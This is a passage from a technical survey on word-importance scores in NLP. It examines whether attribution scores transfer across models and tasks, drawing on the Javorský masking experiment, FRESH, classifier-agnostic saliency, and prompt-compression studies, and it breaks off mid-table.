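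The semicolons mean that the lists are joined end to end, and $W$ and $c$ are learned weights. On the intact validation sets, the PI model reached 85.1% accuracy and the NLI model 78.4%. Most models of the time processed both sentences as one text, which let every hidden state mix information from the two. Javorský and colleagues deliberately gave up this mixing and considered the resulting accuracy good enough.

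### Scores for a sentence without its partner

Each model had its own DiffMask interpreter, with seven small classifiers for the six-layer encoder. Each interpreter trained for four passes over the first 50,000 pairs of its model's training data. The paper's diagram of this training shows a mask on the premise only. According to the caption, the interpreter receives the text of both sentences and the encoder's hidden states for the premise.

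The published code can score a sentence without pairing it with another. The example command in *Word Importance*, the code's documentation, takes a list of single questions and returns a score for every token. This is possible because the two sentences of a pair have separate encoders, so the hidden states of one never depend on the other.

Encoding the sentences separately makes hindsight bias less likely, because an encoder that has read only one sentence has no information about how it relates to another. But scores computed this way do not explain any particular prediction. In a question about learning the guitar, "guitar" gets the same score whether the other question is about guitars, pianos or tax returns. The score is closer to an estimate of how much the model tends to rely on the word across all the sentences this one might be paired with, so it is better suited to measuring word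 significance than to explaining predictions.

Javorský and colleagues then rescaled the last-layer scores $s_i$ so that every sentence has a lowest score of 0 and a highest score of 1:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

One example in *Word Importance* is a Quora question about how coincidence differs from luck. After rescaling, the PI interpreter's scores are 1.00 for "coincidence" and 0.93 for "luck". The next highest are 0.22 for "between" and 0.18 for "difference", and the other four words and the question mark get 0.09 or less.

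Rescaling doesn't change the order of the words, so it has no effect on a test that removes words by rank within a sentence. But it makes scores hard to compare between sentences, because even a sentence with no especially important word must contain a score of 1. The scores for the other nine questions in the documentation mostly look as sensible as the scores for this one. In one question the top score goes to "without", and in another to the "'t" of "haven't", both of which reverse the meaning of their phrases.

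### The masking procedure

The test has a receiving model A and a source model B:

1. Take model A's validation set.
2. Score every token of both sentences with model B's interpreter, and rank the tokens within each sentence.
3. Remove the lowest-scored $x$% of tokens from the first sentence and the lowest-scored $y$% from the second.
4. Give the shortened pairs to model A and measure its accuracy.
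5. Remove the same numbers of tokens at random, measure the accuracy again, and compare the two.

Both $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 121 combinations. Javorský and colleagues tested all of them in both directions, using NLI scores to mask the PI model's input and PI scores to mask the NLI model's input.

The following pair and its scores are invented to illustrate the steps. The first question is "How do I learn to play the guitar quickly?" and the second is the same with "piano" in place of "guitar", so the correct answer is that they are not paraphrases. Suppose the NLI interpreter gives the first question these scores, and gives the second question the same ones, with "piano" at 1.00:

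| How | do | I | learn | to | play | the | guitar | quickly | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Masking 30% removes the question mark, "to" and "do", leaving "How I learn play the guitar quickly". Masking 50% also removes "the" and "How". The PI model then compares "I learn play guitar quickly" with "I learn play piano quickly", and the pair counts as correct if the model still answers that they are not paraphrases.

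Randomly removing five tokens from each question deletes both "guitar" and "piano" in a quarter of draws, leaving nothing to show that the questions are about different instruments. With three tokens removed from each question, this happens in 9% of draws.

### Accuracy in both directions

The table gives accuracy in per cent when the same share of tokens is masked in both sentences. The random columns are calculated from the accuracies and differences that Javorský and colleagues report.

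| Removed from both sentences | PI model, NLI scores | PI model, random | Gap | NLI model, PI scores | NLI model, random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 84.7 | 82.7 | 2.0 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 84.3 | 76.0 | 8.3 | 77.7 | 71.3 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 82.6 | 70.0 | 12.6 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 18.3 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
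| 70% | 70.3 | 54.9 | 15.4 | 58.1 | 48.6 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 63.9 | 51.8 | 12.1 | 43.5 | 40.3 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 0.0 |

Removing 30% of the tokens lowers the PI model's accuracy by 2.5 points when the tokens are selected using NLI scores and by 15.1 points when they are selected at random. The NLI model loses 1.7 points with PI scores and 12.0 with random removal. These gaps are too large to be explained by which pairs were in the validation sets, since the standard error of such a difference is below one point with 6,800 question pairs. However, the experiment used only one trained model for each task, so the results don't show how much the gaps would vary if both models were trained again.

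The wider gap for the PI model doesn't necessarily mean that the NLI scores are better, because the two models start from different accuracies and have different chance levels. When importance scores determine which 50% of words to remove, both models keep 80% of their original advantage over guessing (28.0 of 35.1 points for PI and 36.0 of 45.1 for NLI). When the words are removed at random, the PI model keeps only 28% of its advantage, while the NLI model keeps 52%. At this level, the PI gap is wider because random removal hurts the PI model more. A likely reason is that random removal takes different words from the two questions, so even identical questions no longer match.

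Removing unequal amounts from the two texts gave some stranger results. For example, the PI model did better with 80% of each question removed (67.0%) than with 80% of the first removed and the second intact (62.3%).

### Why the gap is small at both ends

At 0% and 100%, scored and random removal produce the same text, so the gap has to be zero. In between, its size depends partly on how often the two procedures treat a word differently. Suppose each removes a share $r$ of the words. A word goes under scored removal but stays under random removal with probability $r(1-r)$, and the reverse has the same probability, so the expected share of words that they treat differently is

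$$2r(1-r)$$

This is 18% when $r$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and reaches its maximum of 50% when $r$ is 0.5. Any ranking better than chance will therefore tend to show its largest gap near the middle, so the peak at 50%, which appears in both directions, is weak evidence of the quality of these scores.

Javorský and colleagues give a similar explanation for high removal rates, where both procedures remove mostly the same words. For low rates, they say the model is robust enough to cope with losing a few words, even if some are important. They describe the differences at rates up to 20% as "not so significant". That description fits removal from one sentence, where the gaps at 20% are between 3 and 5 points, better than removal from both, where the PI gap is already 8.3 points.

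Although the formula is symmetrical, the gap for PI is 2.0 points at 10% removal and 12.1 points at 90%. At 90%, a ten-word question keeps only one word, but one well-chosen word from each question is still informative for PI, presumably because questions with the same top word are more often paraphrases. One word from a premise and one from a hypothesis help the NLI model much less.

### The same word in different sentences

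Second, Javorský and colleagues wanted scores to depend on context. Scores from traditional measures such as TF-IDF do not. TF-IDF counts how often a word occurs in a text and discounts words common across many texts, so every occurrence of the word in a text gets the same value. In the code's ten sample questions, by contrast, "app" scores 0.98 in "What is the best smartphone app?" and 0.43 in a question about the partition size of a Lenovo phone. "The" occurs eight times in these questions and always scores between 0.01 and 0.06.

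To test this on a larger scale, Javorský and colleagues took words that occurred at least 100 times in the training data and at least 10 times in the validation data. For each word, they subtracted its lowest score from its highest. Most words had large differences, around 0.5 with the PI model and closer to 1 with the NLI model. They attribute the larger NLI differences to the task, since a contradiction often depends on one word or a small group of words.

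The difference between the highest and lowest score can overstate how much a word's scores vary, however, because a single unusual sentence can make it large and it grows with the number of occurrences. If a word's scores were pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten occurrences would give an expected difference of 9/11, or about 0.82. Rescaling also adds variation, because a word's rescaled score can change with its neighbours even if its raw score does not. The steady scores of "the" are evidence against pure noise, but they don't show that the variation in other words' scores is useful.

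A direct test of whether context affects the choice of words would replace each score with the word's average over all sentences and repeat the masking. If accuracy fell, context would be contributing to the choice. Javorský and colleagues did not run this test, so the accuracy results could in principle come from a fixed list of words with one score each.

### Missing comparisons

The experiment compares the scores only with random removal, which is easy to beat because it deletes nouns and verbs as readily as articles. Removing function words first, or the most common words first, would probably work better than random removal, and neither baseline needs a trained model. Since the scores favour content words on average, the results do not show how much of the 12.6-point PI gap at 30% a simple rule would also have achieved. Javorský and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their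 scores with other indicators of word significance. They also list the restriction to English and the need for a large dataset for a semantic task as limitations.

The experiment also did not include own-model masking, such as using the PI model's scores to mask its own input. If the PI model had kept, say, 84% accuracy with half the words removed according to its own scores, instead of the 78.0% it reached with the NLI model's, that would have meant that each model relies on some words that the other's scores miss. Equal accuracy would have suggested that the choice of source model hardly matters for this test. The published figures are compatible with both interpretations.

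The two models also share an architecture, and the two interpreters share a method and nearly all their settings. DiffMask's classifiers take the token's embedding as one of their inputs, so they might easily learn that certain words can usually be masked, whatever the task. The agreement between the two sets of scores could then come partly from DiffMask. A second attribution method would help show how much of it does, and a second architecture would show whether the result depends on encoders that process each sentence separately.

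Javorský and colleagues removed only the lowest-scored words. Their test resembles a sufficiency test, since it measures whether the remaining words are enough for a correct answer. Removing the highest-scored words first would have tested whether the model can answer correctly without them.

### A follow-up with human rankings

The paper ends with a plan to use the scores in practical applications. Javorský and Bojar returned to word importance in *InsBERT* (Osuský, Javorský and Bojar, 2024), which compared the NLI and PI scores with human judgements and with TF-IDF. This supplies part of the missing comparison. The three authors' joint papers from 2025, listed on the *David Javorsky* page of Yvon's institute, ISIR, are about the length of machine translations and about student interpreters.

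The dataset contains 50 English texts of about 57 tokens each, collected from news, literature, poetry, jokes and meeting transcripts. Three annotators, none of them native speakers, chose up to 10% of the words in each text and ranked them by importance. The main measure, overlap, compares the top words of two rankings and gives the most weight to the highest-ranked words. It ranges from 0 for lists with no words in common to 1 for identical lists.

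| Ranking | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.061 | 0.256 |
| PI scores | 0.114 | 0.321 |
| TF-IDF | 0.121 | 0.309 |
| NLI scores | 0.150 | 0.374 |
| Best insertion model | 0.178 | 0.376 |
| Annotators with one another | 0.346 | 0.563 |

Osuský and colleagues introduced insertion models, which are BERT models trained to find extra words inserted into Wikipedia text. They reasoned that a word that looks inserted is probably unimportant. The best version was trained with words drawn at random from a list and without any NLI or paraphrase labels, yet its scores matched the annotators' judgments slightly better than the NLI scores did. So training on a semantic task does not seem necessary for finding the words that people consider important.

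The PI scores did about as well as TF-IDF, slightly worse on overlap and slightly better on correlation. But this version of TF-IDF was weak because it took its word frequencies from only the 50 texts. On news, the NLI scores had a lower overlap (0.047) than random rankings (0.066), while TF-IDF reached 0.126. However, each category has only ten texts, and the order of the methods changes a lot between categories.

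Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and it concerns a different part of the ranking from most of the masking test. The annotators chose the top tenth of the words, whereas the effect of removing 30% of the words depends only on which ones rank near the bottom. The masking results depend on the top tenth alone only when 90% of both sentences is removed. At that level, removal by NLI scores did 12.1 points better than random removal, while removal by PI scores did only 3.2 points better. This fits the human rankings, where the NLI scores also did better, although the two masking results come from different receiving models and texts.

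### Later transfers between models

Two studies from 2026 moved explanations from one model to another and included the own-model reference that the 2023 experiment lacks. Both kept the task the same, so they tested transfer between models but not between tasks.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to rank the parts of an image by their importance to an image classifier. In one experiment, it applied a network trained for one vision transformer to a second, and compared the explanations with those from a network trained for the second model. It used only images that the models classified correctly, reasoning that models that recognise an object tend to rely on similar evidence. The transferred explanations were less faithful than the second model's own, but the drop was smaller than for a competing method that optimises a separate mask for each image. A short adjustment to the new model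 removed most of the drop, and in some cases the adjusted explanations did better than the model's own. At least for images, much of an explanation transferred between models, and a smaller part was specific to one model.

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) borrowed scores to save money. LIME takes about 1,000 queries to explain one prediction, and explaining 50 examples on GPT-4o costs over $100. They computed scores on small, cheap models and used them to explain larger ones. The scores came from LIME and SHAP, a related method that also queries the model on altered inputs. The experiments covered twelve models of the 2024 generation and three main tasks: sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and short answers. They tested how well the small model's explanations predicted the large model's outputs on altered inputs, compared with the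 large model's own explanations. The borrowed explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of the large model's own and cut costs by 90.5%.

That 90% is partly a result of selection. Liu and colleagues accept a small model for a task only if a statistical test on up to 50 examples indicates that its explanations reach at least 90% of the original fidelity. They also discard every input on which the two models give different answers, because disagreement suggests that the models treat the input differently. Javorský and colleagues could not have applied this second filter, because their models use different labels, such as "contradiction" and "paraphrase", which can't be checked for agreement. They therefore tested their scores on every pair in the validation set, including those that the source model would have misjudged in its own task.

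## The view that importance belongs to the text, not to one model

In the cross-task experiment, each model kept working on words selected by the other model's scores. A natural explanation is that the scores reflect something in the sentences themselves. Every trained network has quirks that come from its random starting weights, its architecture and accidents of its training data. Words that matter only because of one network's quirks should be of little use to another network, so the selected words probably carry information that more than one model can use.

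On this view, masking the explained model's own input is a weaker test than masking another model's. A model's output can stay the same because the remaining words are informative or because they happen to trigger one of its quirks, and either case counts as a success. A second model helps to distinguish the two cases, especially if it has little in common with the first. The cross-task experiment changed the task but kept the architecture and the attribution method, while other experiments kept the task and changed almost everything else.

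### Film reviews and a word-counting classifier

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, wanted to shorten film reviews to their most telling sentences. They had no reviews in which people had marked those sentences, so they needed another way to judge the result. They trained a convolutional network on 25,000 reviews from IMDB, each labelled positive or negative. The network computes an embedding for each sentence and combines these into one for the whole review, so they could score each sentence separately.

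To get the scores, they told the network that the opposite of its own prediction was correct and computed the gradient of the resulting error. If $\delta_i$ is the gradient that reaches sentence $i$ and $s_i$ is the sentence's embedding, the score is

$$|w_i| = |\langle \delta_i, s_i \rangle|$$

This is gradient × input, summed over the embedding and stripped of its sign.

They then gave the top-scored sentences from 25,000 other reviews to a reference model, a Naive Bayes classifier trained on full reviews. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order, so it has little in common with the network except the training data. For comparison, they also selected sentences at random and with a simpler method based on ready-made Word2Vec embeddings. The table shows the reference model's accuracy in per cent.

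| Sentences kept | Chosen by the network | Chosen with Word2Vec | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.04 | 83.04 | 83.04 |
| 50% | 82.74 | 81.98 | 79.79 |
| 33% | 82.72 | 80.39 | 76.72 |
| 25% | 82.94 | 80.18 | 74.87 |
| 20% | 82.84 | 79.70 | 73.20 |

Naive Bayes is 0.2 points less accurate on the fifth of each review that the network chose than on the full review, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 0.24 points for 25,000 reviews. It is almost ten points less accurate on a random fifth. Keeping the first and last sentences, a common rule of thumb, gave 68.62% accuracy, compared with 74.48% for two random sentences and 81.71% for the network's top two.

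The design may make the network's scores look better than they are, because the network processes the whole review and makes a prediction before it scores any sentence. If it tends to keep sentences that agree with its prediction, the extract conveys that prediction along with the evidence, and the reference model's accuracy partly measures how good the prediction was. Dropping the sign of the scores lets sentences on both sides score highly, though not necessarily equally often. The cross-task experiment is less prone to this problem, at least if its scores came from single sentences without their partners, as in the published code.

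### Training the second classifier on the extracts

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used a similar arrangement to build classifiers that come with an explanation. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a first classifier on full texts, and score the words with its attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep only the highest-scored words, or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
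3. Train a second classifier on these extracts alone, and use it for the actual predictions.

The second classifier receives only the words the method picked, so the discarded words cannot have influenced its prediction. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only for this second classifier, and the scores need not explain the first one. Discarding the other words also does not show why the method picked these or how the second classifier uses them.

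Both classifiers were versions of BERT. The table gives the average F1 over five training runs when FRESH kept the top-scored words.

| Task | Words kept | Full text | Attention scores | Gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Answers about a passage, true or false | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
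| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The second classifier performs almost as well on words selected from long reviews as on the full text, presumably because long reviews repeat their verdict. Single sentences average 17 words, of which the classifier gets only three or four, so it matters much more which words are selected. On these sentences, selecting words by attention scores works better than selecting them by gradients, by 13 points. Other researchers have since used FRESH to compare attribution methods. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), a classifier trained on words chosen by DeepLift, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, reached an F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for the full text.

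A test that retrains the second classifier is easier to pass than the one Javorský and colleagues used, because the classifier can adapt to fragments. It can also learn to exploit the selection itself, like the digit recogniser that needed only one pixel.

Jain and colleagues also replaced the second classifier with people. Three crowd workers per example labelled 100 film reviews and 100 passages with a question and answer, seeing only the extracts. With FRESH's unbroken extracts, they classified 92% of the reviews correctly, against 84% with random passages of the same length and 99% with passages that people had chosen. When the extracts were scattered words, they classified 87% correctly with FRESH's words and 65% with random ones. People are unlikely to share BERT's quirks, so the film-review results are good evidence that the scores reflect something in the text. The question-answering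 results are much weaker evidence, because people got 69% right with FRESH's unbroken extracts and 65% with random ones, a difference of four examples.

### Finding everything a classifier could use

In the computer vision paper *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) aimed for a method that does not depend on any one model. They wanted to mark every part of an image that could help a classifier recognise it. In medical imaging, for example, a doctor needs to see all the signs of a disease, including those a particular network ignores.

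They explain the difficulty with an imaginary dataset in which every image consists of two identical halves. Two classifiers are equally accurate, but one uses only the left half and the other only the right. A perfect explanation of either classifier marks only the half that classifier uses, so it misses half of the useful evidence.

Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and one model relies on "dull" while another relies on "boring". Keeping only the words that score highest for the first model may remove the only word the second model uses. The second model's accuracy would then fall even though the scores describe the first model perfectly. If both models can use "dull", the test succeeds when that word remains, whether or not "boring" was scored correctly. High accuracy after masking therefore shows that the remaining words contain enough information for the prediction,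 but not that they contain all the relevant information.

To find all the evidence, Żołna and colleagues changed the training objective. A method that explains one classifier $f$ looks for the mask-producing network $m$ with the highest value of $S(m, f)$. In their version, $S$ is high when covering the marked pixels makes the classifier uncertain and when the mask marks few pixels. The classifier-agnostic method averages this value over classifiers:

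$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}_f\big[S(m, f)\big], \qquad p(f) \propto \exp\big(-L(m, f)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the classification error, so better classifiers get more weight. For the images with two identical halves, the left-half and right-half classifiers have equal weight, and the mask must cover both halves to confuse both classifiers.

Since nobody can average over all possible classifiers, Żołna and colleagues kept training one classifier on intact and masked images, saved up to 30 earlier versions of it, and trained the mask network against versions drawn at random. They measured how often a box around the marked area failed to match the object's true position. The error rate was 36.1%, compared with 53.5% when the classifier stayed fixed and 34.3% for a system trained on true positions. Training against only the newest version gave 36.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from continuing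 to train the classifier rather than from using several versions.

They then tested the masks on 37 networks: 20 with the same architecture but different starting weights, and 17 others. When only the marked pixels remained, these networks did better with the classifier-agnostic masks. When the masks covered the marked pixels instead, most of the networks also failed on images masked for the fixed classifier. But filling the holes from the surrounding pixels with a simple program greatly improved accuracy on these images, and did not improve it for the classifier-agnostic masks. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the fixed-classifier masks had acted as adversarial patterns, which confuse a network without hiding the object.

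The patterns were trained against one network, but they caused errors in most of the others too. This is a problem for the argument from quirks, because networks trained on the same images evidently share some of their quirks. Agreement between networks therefore can't always distinguish a quirk from real information.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared the two approaches more carefully in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. With well-chosen settings, the localisation error was 35.7% for masks trained against a fixed classifier and 33.4% for classifier-agnostic ones, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the original gap. They also say the two approaches reflect "fundamentally different notions of saliency". A mask trained against a fixed classifier shows what matters to that classifier, while a classifier-agnostic mask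 shows what any classifier might use and, they warn, may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

In one test, they removed the marked pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy dropped steeply with both kinds of mask, but more with the classifier-agnostic ones. A new classifier can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. For example, if every image had two identical halves and the old classifier used only one, removing that half would not lower a new classifier's accuracy.

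### Compressing prompts with a small model's scores

Some applications only need importance scores to transfer from one model to another. For example, a company that pays for each token it sends to a large language model would like to drop the unimportant ones, and it doesn't care what the scoring model relied on. In *FrugalPrompt*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) scored tokens with a 110-million-parameter BERT model and sent the highest-scored 80%, 60% or 50%, in their original order, to five much larger models. They used two attribution methods for transformers, GlobEnc and DecompX, and 1,000 examples for each of four tasks.

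When given only half of the tokens, selected using GlobEnc, all five models stayed within about three points of their full-prompt accuracy on sentiment classification. In mathematics, the smallest model, Llama-3 8B, fell from 78.6% of problems solved to 14.6%. Raiyan and colleagues also tested the best model on each task with random tokens and with the lowest-scored ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the random column gives the range of two runs.

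| Task and model | Kept | GlobEnc | DecompX | Random | Lowest by GlobEnc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, o3-mini (full prompt 95.7) | 80% | 95.6 | 84.2 | 94.2–95.1 | 91.4 |
| | 50% | 93.2 | 64.1 | 88.6–89.3 | 62.6 |
| Question answering, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (88.0) | 80% | 87.9 | 85.6 | 83.7–85.0 | 76.4 |
| | 50% | 82.7 | 77.4 | 71.3–73.4 | 62.5 |
| Mathematics, o3-mini (96.1) | 80% | 72.4 | 85.0 | 37.3–38.1 | 4.0 |
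| | 50% | 33.2 | 53.3 | 1.1–5.8 | 1.4 |

Compression works worst in mathematics, but the scores are most informative there. With a fifth of the tokens removed, o3-mini solves 85% of the problems when DecompX scores guide the removal and less than 40% when the removal is random. A word problem needs nearly all of its numbers and connecting words, so any deletion hurts accuracy and the choice of tokens matters a lot. In sentiment classification, a random half of the text is enough for 89% accuracy, so no score can improve much on random selection. The accuracy a model keeps is therefore a poor measure of the scores without a random baseline like the one in the cross-task experiment.

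The sentiment results also show that DecompX scores clearly failed to transfer. They did much worse than random, and o3-mini was less accurate with the top half of the tokens by DecompX score (64.1%) than with the bottom half (69.6%). Yet DecompX has done better than the other method in attribution tests on the kind of model that supplied the scores.

Raiyan and colleagues suggest that the good results with random and lowest-scored tokens may arise because test questions appeared in the models' training data. They concede that ordinary robustness to missing words could also explain these results.

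They also offer a theorem about when deletion is safe. Let $f(D)$ be the increase in the large model's error when the tokens in $D$ disappear, and let $s_i$ be the small model's score for token $i$. The theorem assumes that deleting token $i$ alone does at most $C s_i$ of harm, and that each pair of deleted tokens adds at most $\gamma$ beyond their separate effects. If the tokens go one at a time, the $k$-th deletion adds at most its own $C s_i$ plus $\gamma$ for each of the $k-1$ tokens already gone. For $q$ deletions, this sums to

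$$f(D) \leq C \sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, q(q-1)$$

Deleting the lowest-scored tokens makes the first term as small as possible but has no effect on the second. With 20 deletions there are 190 pairs, and with 50 there are 1,225, which would explain why performance falls so quickly on tasks with many dependencies between words. The theorem does not show that scores transfer, because its first assumption is that BERT's scores limit the harm to a different and far larger model. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check this.

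Small and large models resemble each other in some ways that would help importance scores transfer between them. In *DAC* (2025), the token-by-token uncertainty of a 0.5-billion-parameter model has an average correlation of 0.835 with that of a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. *Sentinel* (2025) used the attention of eleven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to select context for a larger one. All eleven gave useful results, with average scores from 34.88 to 37.27, compared with 36.27 for the full context.

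### Importance for a purpose

The contrast between sentiment and mathematics suggests that a word's importance cannot depend on the text alone. The word "three" in a film review may be useless for judging the review's sentiment but essential for counting the film's sequels. A more defensible view is that importance depends on both the text and the task, and that much the same words will be important for different models performing the same task.

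*AttnCompress* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to shorten the input of agents that fix software bugs. These agents open files and run tests for dozens of steps, so the record of their work soon becomes very long. The small model splits the record into blocks, and its attention determines which blocks to keep for the agent's next step. Across three agent models, this cut the input by 42% and lowered the average share of solved tasks only from 55.2% to 53.2%.

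The choice of small model made little difference. Zeng and colleagues tried five small models from three families. Depending on the small model, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-30B solved between 43.5% and 46.5% of 200 tasks, and one based on Gemini 3 Flash solved between 68.5% and 72.5%. Repeated runs with the same small model varied by about two points, so these differences are mostly noise. Of the blocks in each small model's top fifth, 62% to 66% were also in the top fifth by Qwen3-Coder's own attention.

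On a separate set of 100 tasks, the agent solved 42 with the full method and 35 with randomly chosen blocks. It solved 39 when the method dropped single tokens instead of whole blocks, which can break the syntax of code, and 37 when the method judged each block only once. These gaps are small for 100 tasks, but judging blocks only once could plausibly hurt, because an agent may suspect one file and find twenty steps later that the fault is in another, which changes the part of the record it needs. Most of the remaining failures also occurred because the method had removed a file path or an error message that later turned out to matter.

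In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) define importance for a fixed purpose, summarising. They reason that if something in a document is important, it is hard to summarise the document without mentioning it, so they score a statement from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries include it. This definition doesn't use a classifier, and it allows for degrees of importance.

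Language models agree more about which statements in a document are important when the question is tied to a summary. When Ai and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 directly for the most important statements, agreement between the two models, measured by F1, was 0.46. It rose to 0.64 after each model had seen a worked example. When the researchers instead gave the models a summary and asked which statements contributed to it, agreement was 0.72 without an example and 0.77 with one. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, since matching statements to a summary leaves less to opinion. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from the vagueness of the direct question, and the models' agreement on a well-defined version gives some support to the view that importance belongs to the text.

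### Cheap proxies for larger models

Beyond compression, a proxy model can estimate which parts of the context a larger model used for its answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, started from single deletion, which scores each passage by how much less likely the model's response becomes without it. This takes one run per passage, which is a lot of compute for a model with 70 billion parameters, so they used smaller models from the same Llama family to compute the scores for the large model's response. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the large model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model.

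Proxies and other shortcuts together made the computation more than 300 times faster. The approximate scores also did better when compared with passages that people had marked as important than when compared with the large model's own scores. The view predicts this, because what a small model shares with a large one should mostly be the evidence in the text.

Agreement is much lower between less closely related models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about a passage. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer moved towards yes or no. They measured agreement by squared correlation, on which the two Llama proxies would score about 0.88 and 0.77. The median over all pairs of models was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects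 of deleting a sentence. Shuffled scores gave 0.18, and repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.91.

When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.17. This low figure is the more relevant one for the cross-task experiment, which also works with single words. However, masking 30% of the words only requires agreement about which words rank near the bottom, not about the effect of each word.

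They also found that the open models attended to similar sentences, with a median squared correlation of 0.90 in their average attention to each sentence. But one model's attention predicted almost nothing about the effect of deleting a sentence from another model's input (0.002). The agreement that Zeng and colleagues found between the attention of small and large models is therefore weak evidence that the chosen blocks matter, and their comparison with random blocks is better evidence.

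Transfer worked best where the text had one obvious piece of evidence. For the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time. For the other two-thirds, the figure was 47%. In the first group, chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%, so much of what transfers in these easy cases can be found without a model.

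One way to limit the damage is to use the proxy only to shortlist passages. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that the ten passages the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranks highest include 85% of those with unusually high scores in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model can then score just these ten. *Focus-LIME* (2026) does the same for LIME on long documents. A model that takes less compute rules out the irrelevant parts, and LIME queries the target model only about the rest.

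## The view that an explanation must be tested on the model it explains

Focus-LIME computes its final scores on the target model because that is the model whose prediction needs explaining. The same reasoning leads to an objection to cross-model masking. When an experimenter uses the NLI model's scores to mask the PI model's input, the resulting accuracy measures how well the PI model performs on the words it received. It does not measure whether the scores are faithful to the NLI model, because the test never runs the NLI model on a masked sentence.

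### Faithful to which model?

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They do not defend this assumption. Cross-model testing would be safe if it were true, but a classifier that relies on "dull" and one that relies on "boring" agree on every review that contains both words, so the assumption fails at least for some sets of texts. It also could not justify the cross-task experiment, because a model that outputs "contradiction" and a model that outputs "paraphrase" do not make the same predictions.

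Results for one model also don't reliably predict results for another. Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, reports that earlier research found no single attribution method that was best across models, tasks or even the texts within one dataset.

Some researchers test explanations on other models, but for a different purpose. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave one model's written reasoning to other models and found that it often led them to the same behaviour. They call this property generalization, and they want to know whether an explanation captures patterns in the problem or only peculiarities of the model that wrote it.

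*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for attribution scores. It discusses Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging each input's contribution over many combinations of the others. The method must fill in the inputs that a combination leaves out. It can ignore the known inputs when doing so, which tests the model even on unlikely combinations, or it can use values that normally occur with them. Suppose a bank's model uses income and ignores education, but the two are correlated. The first approach is true to the model and gives education no credit. The second is true to the data and gives education some credit, because it carries information about income. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and a different approach did better in each of their two examples,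 credit risk and biological discovery. This choice requires access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates scores from data and predictions alone, is meant only to be true to the data.

Javorský and colleagues were measuring meaning rather than explaining a model, so their goal is closer to being true to the data. They conclude that their scores are robust to the choice of task and reflect word importance, but not that the scores faithfully explain either model. The objection therefore applies to a stronger reading of their experiment than their own.

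### Own-model masking is partly circular

An alternative is to mask the source model's own input. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that this does not measure faithfulness either. A deletion test measures how much the output changes when words are removed, which is itself a way of scoring words. If the test removes one word, comprehensiveness equals the score that single deletion gives that word, so no other method can score higher than single deletion. If it removes several words, the match is looser, but the test still measures how well two attribution methods agree.

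Ju and colleagues demonstrated this on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They compared single deletion with two other methods. Marg replaces a word with others to which BERT assigns high probability in that position and averages the results. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing everything around it with padding, a token that carries no content. The table shows results for three versions of the masking test, where higher scores are better.

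| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words with BERT's suggestions | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
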